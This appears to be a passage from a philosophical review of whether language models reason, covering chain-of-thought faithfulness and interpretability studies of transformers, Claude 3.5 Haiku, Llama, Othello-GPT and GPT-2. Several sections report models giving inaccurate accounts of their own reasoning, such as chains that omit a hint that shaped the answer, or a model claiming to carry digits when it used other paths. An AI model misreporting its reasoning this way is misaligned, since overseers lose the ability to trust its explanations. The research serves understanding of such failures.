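Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. A hint might lead a model to produce arguments for the hinted answer, and those arguments might then lead it to give that answer. The chain would omit the hint, but the written steps would still be part of the cause of the answer. They found cases in which the hint affected the answer partly through steps that never mentioned it.

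Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. Two Llama models stayed below 50 per cent, and for hints hidden in the formatting, more attempts made little difference. A user normally reads only one chain, and a mention in another attempt doesn't make that one complete. Their more modest conclusion, that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that the stated reasoning had no effect, is well supported.

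### Whether to call it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling a model's chain of thought "thinking", because the name has little evidence behind it and encourages false trust. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. In one of their experiments, people who saw a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. In another, the chains most useful for training other models were the hardest for readers to follow.

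They don't deny that the text helps. They suggest thinking of it as something the model has learned to add to its own prompt. For a task T, a useful addition A is one for which

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

This formula can hold whether or not A makes sense to a reader. The successive positions of the ball satisfy it, and in that case we know why they help: each one is the information that the next pass needs. So the formula leaves open whether a chain is reasoning, and the answer may differ from one task to another.

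They also discuss the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes. A person's "aha" marks a sudden change of mind, but they say that the model has no such internal state and that its next pass differs from the last only by one more token. This conclusion is premature, because the network computes a great deal before it produces "aha", and later passes can use those results. Researchers would have to test whether the word marks the discovery of an error or is a pattern learned from human writing.

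Bubeck holds the opposing view, that the model behind the unit distance proof did its reasoning in the chain of thought. This view is strongest for problems like the five cups, where each step needs the one before. If no other software was involved, a long argument of this kind had to pass through the written tokens. But the tokens might not mean what they seem to mean. A model could write "apple" for cup 1 and "pear" for cup 2 and track the ball just as well. Outsiders can't run the tests described here on the original chain because OpenAI hasn't published it.

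### People who misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

Although the shoppers resemble a model that follows a hint and gives other reasons, they explained their choice after making it, so the explanation couldn't have caused the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can cause it. The shoppers are more like a model that is asked afterwards how it added two numbers and describes carrying digits, when its network did something else. A chain of thought is more like working on paper, which can be essential to a sum even if the person leaves out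 some steps or writes things that don't matter.

The shoppers' explanations are no evidence that they reasoned their way to their choice of stockings, though nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. The same applies to an unfaithful chain of thought. If the stated premises had no effect on the answer, the model didn't draw its conclusion from them, so the text is no evidence that it meets Boghossian's taking condition. The model may still have reasoned in some other way. The transformers that wrote only dots did the sums correctly, and a model that picks C because a professor favours C has made a fairly sensible inference, even though it wrote down a different one.

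A faithful chain of thought doesn't guarantee deduction either, since a model might accurately report that it guessed. Barez and colleagues describe a model working on a triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly writes that the longest side is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The model might have recalculated the side or remembered the triangle, which is common in textbooks.

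## What has been found inside the networks

The written steps alone can't show whether a model calculated the side of a triangle or remembered it. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activity, the numbers it computes for every token at every layer.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can use probes to find out what information a network's activity contains, and they have also used them to look for beliefs. If a probe can predict from the activity whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural, the activity contains that information.

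A probe can find information in a network's activity that the network doesn't use. Similarly, people can learn to judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car. A complicated probe may also compute part of the answer itself. The activity contains traces of every word in an argument, so a probe capable of logic might compute whether the argument is valid even if the network never had.

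In an intervention, researchers change a network's activity and see whether its output changes. They can disable part of the network by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, or they can swap in activity from a different input. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made models worse at matching verbs to subjects, so the models had been using that information. They also suggest a way to find the cause of an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies the subject as plural. If changing the activity to represent a singular subject corrects the verb, the model probably made the error because it had misrepresented the subject.

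Researchers use interventions to find circuits, the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour. A circuit is necessary if disabling it makes the model do worse, and sufficient if disabling everything else does not.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs like this one:

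```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a prompt for the value of z. The real programs had 17 lines, many of them irrelevant, with up to four steps between the question and the number. If we read the lines as equations, they are premises, and "z = 8" follows from them whatever the letters stand for.

At first the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned a shortcut: give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. The shortcut worked well because long chains often began on those lines. Much later its accuracy rose again, and the finished model got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

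To find out how, the researchers changed the 8 in a program to another digit, recorded the activity, and copied pieces of it into a run on the original program. If a piece made the model answer with the new digit, it carried the number. In the middle layers, attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, moved the number from the right-hand side of one line to the right-hand side of the next. One head worked on both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reused a procedure instead of keeping a separate one for each step.

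The researchers also found that separate parts of the activity represented the digit and the letter. Swapping only the digit part changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the letter part did so 87 per cent of the time. So the network had learned to attach any digit to any letter, the kind of ability Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols.

However, when the answer is on the first line, the finished model still tends to use the shortcut, sending the answer straight to the end of the program without following the chain. The model builds the general method on top of the shortcut and uses that method when the shortcut would fail. A correct answer could therefore come from either one.

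Wu and colleagues say the method can follow chains of any depth, but their programs never needed more than four steps. Even at four steps, the researchers lost track of the number partway along the chain, although the model still answered correctly. A method that needs more layers for more steps must also run out of layers eventually.

Ordinary language models have something similar. Feng and Steinhardt, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that models mark which things belong together. Given the sentence "Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", for example, a model would add one tag to "Ann" and "Paris" and another to "Bob" and "Rome". Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied had such tags, and the tags still worked when they moved them from one task to another.

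### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron usually has several unrelated functions, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", which more often correspond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced each other in the copy, then tested their findings by altering the original model.

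One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", which it might simply have learned to associate with Dallas. But in the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

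This is good evidence that the model inferred Austin in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, without writing "Texas" down. A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. Both steps depend on particular facts about Texas, so they are content-specific in Shea's sense. But the second step can use whichever state the first one supplies, which a memorised answer about Dallas couldn't do.

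Another experiment separated the parts of a thought more cleanly. Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. By changing features inside the network, they could replace "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another. Each time, the answer changed to match while the other two parts stayed the same. Features from an English prompt also worked in the other languages. This looks like the structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, in which a thought has separable parts. However, to replace "opposite" with "synonym", the researchers had to set the features to six times their normal strength, which put the network in a state it would hardly reach by itself.

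The study also found that a model can prepare a word well in advance while writing one token at a time, which bears on the claim that models only predict the next word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it wrote any of that line, and suppressing them changed the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

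These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the network does. Their examples show that a commercial model can infer in two steps, but not how often it does.

### Adding with partial rules

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

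Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when they traced how it produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums separately, so its explanation is not evidence of how it adds.

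This method is unusual, but it never makes a mistake if the estimate is always within four of the true sum and the last digit is always right. The model also uses part of the method outside bare sums. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was active when the model had to date an article in volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two final 9s, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

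Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a larger patchwork of simple rules in four open models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to any subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the score of some answers, and the model outputs 158 because it has the highest total score. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons in the smaller Llama model to rules of this kind.

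They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model may have kept some of its accuracy because several rules support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when neurons from several of the rules that applied to the same problem were disabled. In another of the models, Pythia, disabling 25 neurons in each layer was enough to bring accuracy almost to zero.

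Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following an algorithm or memorising the answers. This puts the models somewhere between the giant table of sums and the child's rule for carrying. When the models got a sum wrong, they had plenty of relevant rules, but the rules gave the right answer slightly too little support, which doesn't happen to someone who carries correctly.

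The models had to answer immediately, though, and they read each number up to 1,000 or so as a single token. The schoolbook method needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn it. A reasoning model can also write a sum out in columns, and these experiments don't show what happens inside the network when it does.

### The rules of Othello

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Interventions on Othello-GPT's internal picture of the board showed that the model uses it to predict legal moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) points out that there are far too many possible games for the model to have just memorised them.

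Probe results depend heavily on what researchers look for. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first looked for black and white discs. The simplest kind of probe misread more than a fifth of the squares, so they needed a more complicated one. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked instead for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and the simplest probe was then right more than 99 per cent of the time. The network had represented the board clearly, but in terms that the earlier researchers hadn't thought of.

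Othello-GPT seems to have many local versions of the rule about trapping discs, whereas a person who knows the rule can apply it anywhere on the board. For example, if the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This local rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In the layer where the rules are most common, short ones described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. To test the rules, the researchers chose two patterns of discs that each made the same move legal, and disabled the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth in 34 per cent of the positions with that pattern, but in only 8 per cent of the positions where the other pattern made the move legal. So the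 rules affect the network's predictions, but in most positions something else also supports the right move.

The network may have an algorithm even if it looks like a collection of local checks. A transformer has to consider all the squares at once, in a few layers, so even a perfect method might need a separate copy of the rule for each square. The network's errors are a better reason to doubt that it has an algorithm. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that its probability of making an illegal move rises during the game to about 7 per cent near the end, while a short program could play thousands of games without an illegal move.

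The training data also affects what a network learns. The usual Othello-GPT learned from games of random legal moves. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment with a version that learned from real championship games. Given two different openings that led to the same board, this version predicted a move after one opening but not after the other. The rules depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so the network had learned something about how games usually go.

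### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a mechanism of deduction in GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019 with 345 million weights. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to C than to B.

The early layers favour B, because "all A are" came before B in the first premise. Other attention heads detect that B appears in both premises. A head in the middle of the network then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. The researchers searched for the suppressing head by replacing the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and looking for activity that could restore the model's preference for C.

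This circuit was necessary and sufficient for arguments about letters. It also worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is". When they used ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary. It was sufficient if the premises were true, but not if they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond."

Kim and colleagues conclude that beliefs stored in other attention heads contaminate the circuit. The result about false premises doesn't quite show this, because the circuit alone did worse than the whole network. If the other heads only interfered, disabling them should have helped, so something outside the circuit must have been helping. Another of their experiments is better evidence. In an argument of this form, it shouldn't matter whether the subject is pilots or plumbers. Changing the subject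 made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but it did when they were words, although the size of the effect varied a great deal. Larger models also mix up validity and plausibility, since their internal directions for the two overlap.

The task also has a problem, because the supposedly wrong answer, "all A are B", repeats a premise and is therefore valid too. The model only has to choose a new conclusion over a restated premise, so the task doesn't test whether it can reject an invalid conclusion. A circuit that suppresses whichever term appears twice might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C. That would be a fallacy, like concluding that all cats are dogs because both are animals. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results don't rule this out.

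GPT-2 Medium was right more than 60 per cent of the time on only four of the 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. On another valid form (all A are B, no C are B, therefore no C are A), the model was right 4 per cent of the time. So the circuit doesn't give the model a general ability to reason with syllogisms.

### Which accounts of inference the networks satisfy

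All of these networks probably satisfy Buckner's lenient account on the tasks described here, since none relies only on memorised answers. Even Othello-GPT's local rules combine to handle boards it has never seen. Shea's standard, that the same mechanism should work whatever the content, separates the networks better.

| Network and task | Does one mechanism work whatever the content? | Main doubt about whether it applies a logical rule |
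|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, assignments | Yes, for any letter and digit | Tested only on short chains |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, state capitals | Partly, since the second step accepts different states | The steps rely on facts, not logic |
| Llama 3, arithmetic | Mostly not, since many rules cover only certain numbers | The rules sometimes give the wrong total |
| Othello-GPT, legal moves | Mostly not, since different squares have different rules | Some rules are false and need correcting |
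| GPT-2 Medium, syllogisms | Yes for letters, less clearly for words | It may only suppress a repeated term |

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter account also requires sentence-like parts and a logical rule. The transformer that follows assignments comes closest to meeting it, because it represents letters and digits separately and, in effect, substitutes equals for equals. Millière and Buckner call it a clear case of content-independent computation, but they leave open whether its representations have a sentence-like format and whether its rule would hold in other circumstances, and so whether it meets the stricter standard. None of these experiments tested for Boghossian's taking condition.

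It is unclear how far the results apply to the models that proved theorems in 2026. The assignment and Othello networks have fewer than 40 million weights, and each was trained only on its own task. The details vary even among ordinary language models. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression of the repeated term in larger versions of GPT-2 and in a small Llama model, but in Qwen models it happened at a different place in the prompt. In the larger versions of GPT-2, the attention heads also contributed in more complicated ways. Two models with the same score may therefore have different mechanisms.

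The small networks show that training on examples can produce a general method, and that a shortcut can remain alongside it. They don't establish a limit on what larger networks can learn. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was nearly perfect on syllogisms of many forms, both valid and invalid, so it must use a better method than the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, whether in a single pass or in the text it writes before answering.

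Researchers are now studying deduction in larger models, including the reasoning steps they write out, as in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines how consistent and specific circuits are. If different examples of one task depend on different parts of a network, or the same parts also serve unrelated tasks, finding a circuit explains less about how the model reasons.

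Reasoning models are harder to explain, because most of these experiments show only how a network produces one token. A long proof takes many thousands of tokens. Even if each pass through the network relied on partial rules, the written steps could build on each other to form a general method. To find that method, researchers would have to follow the same information through both the network and the text. Only OpenAI could do that at present for the unit distance proof.
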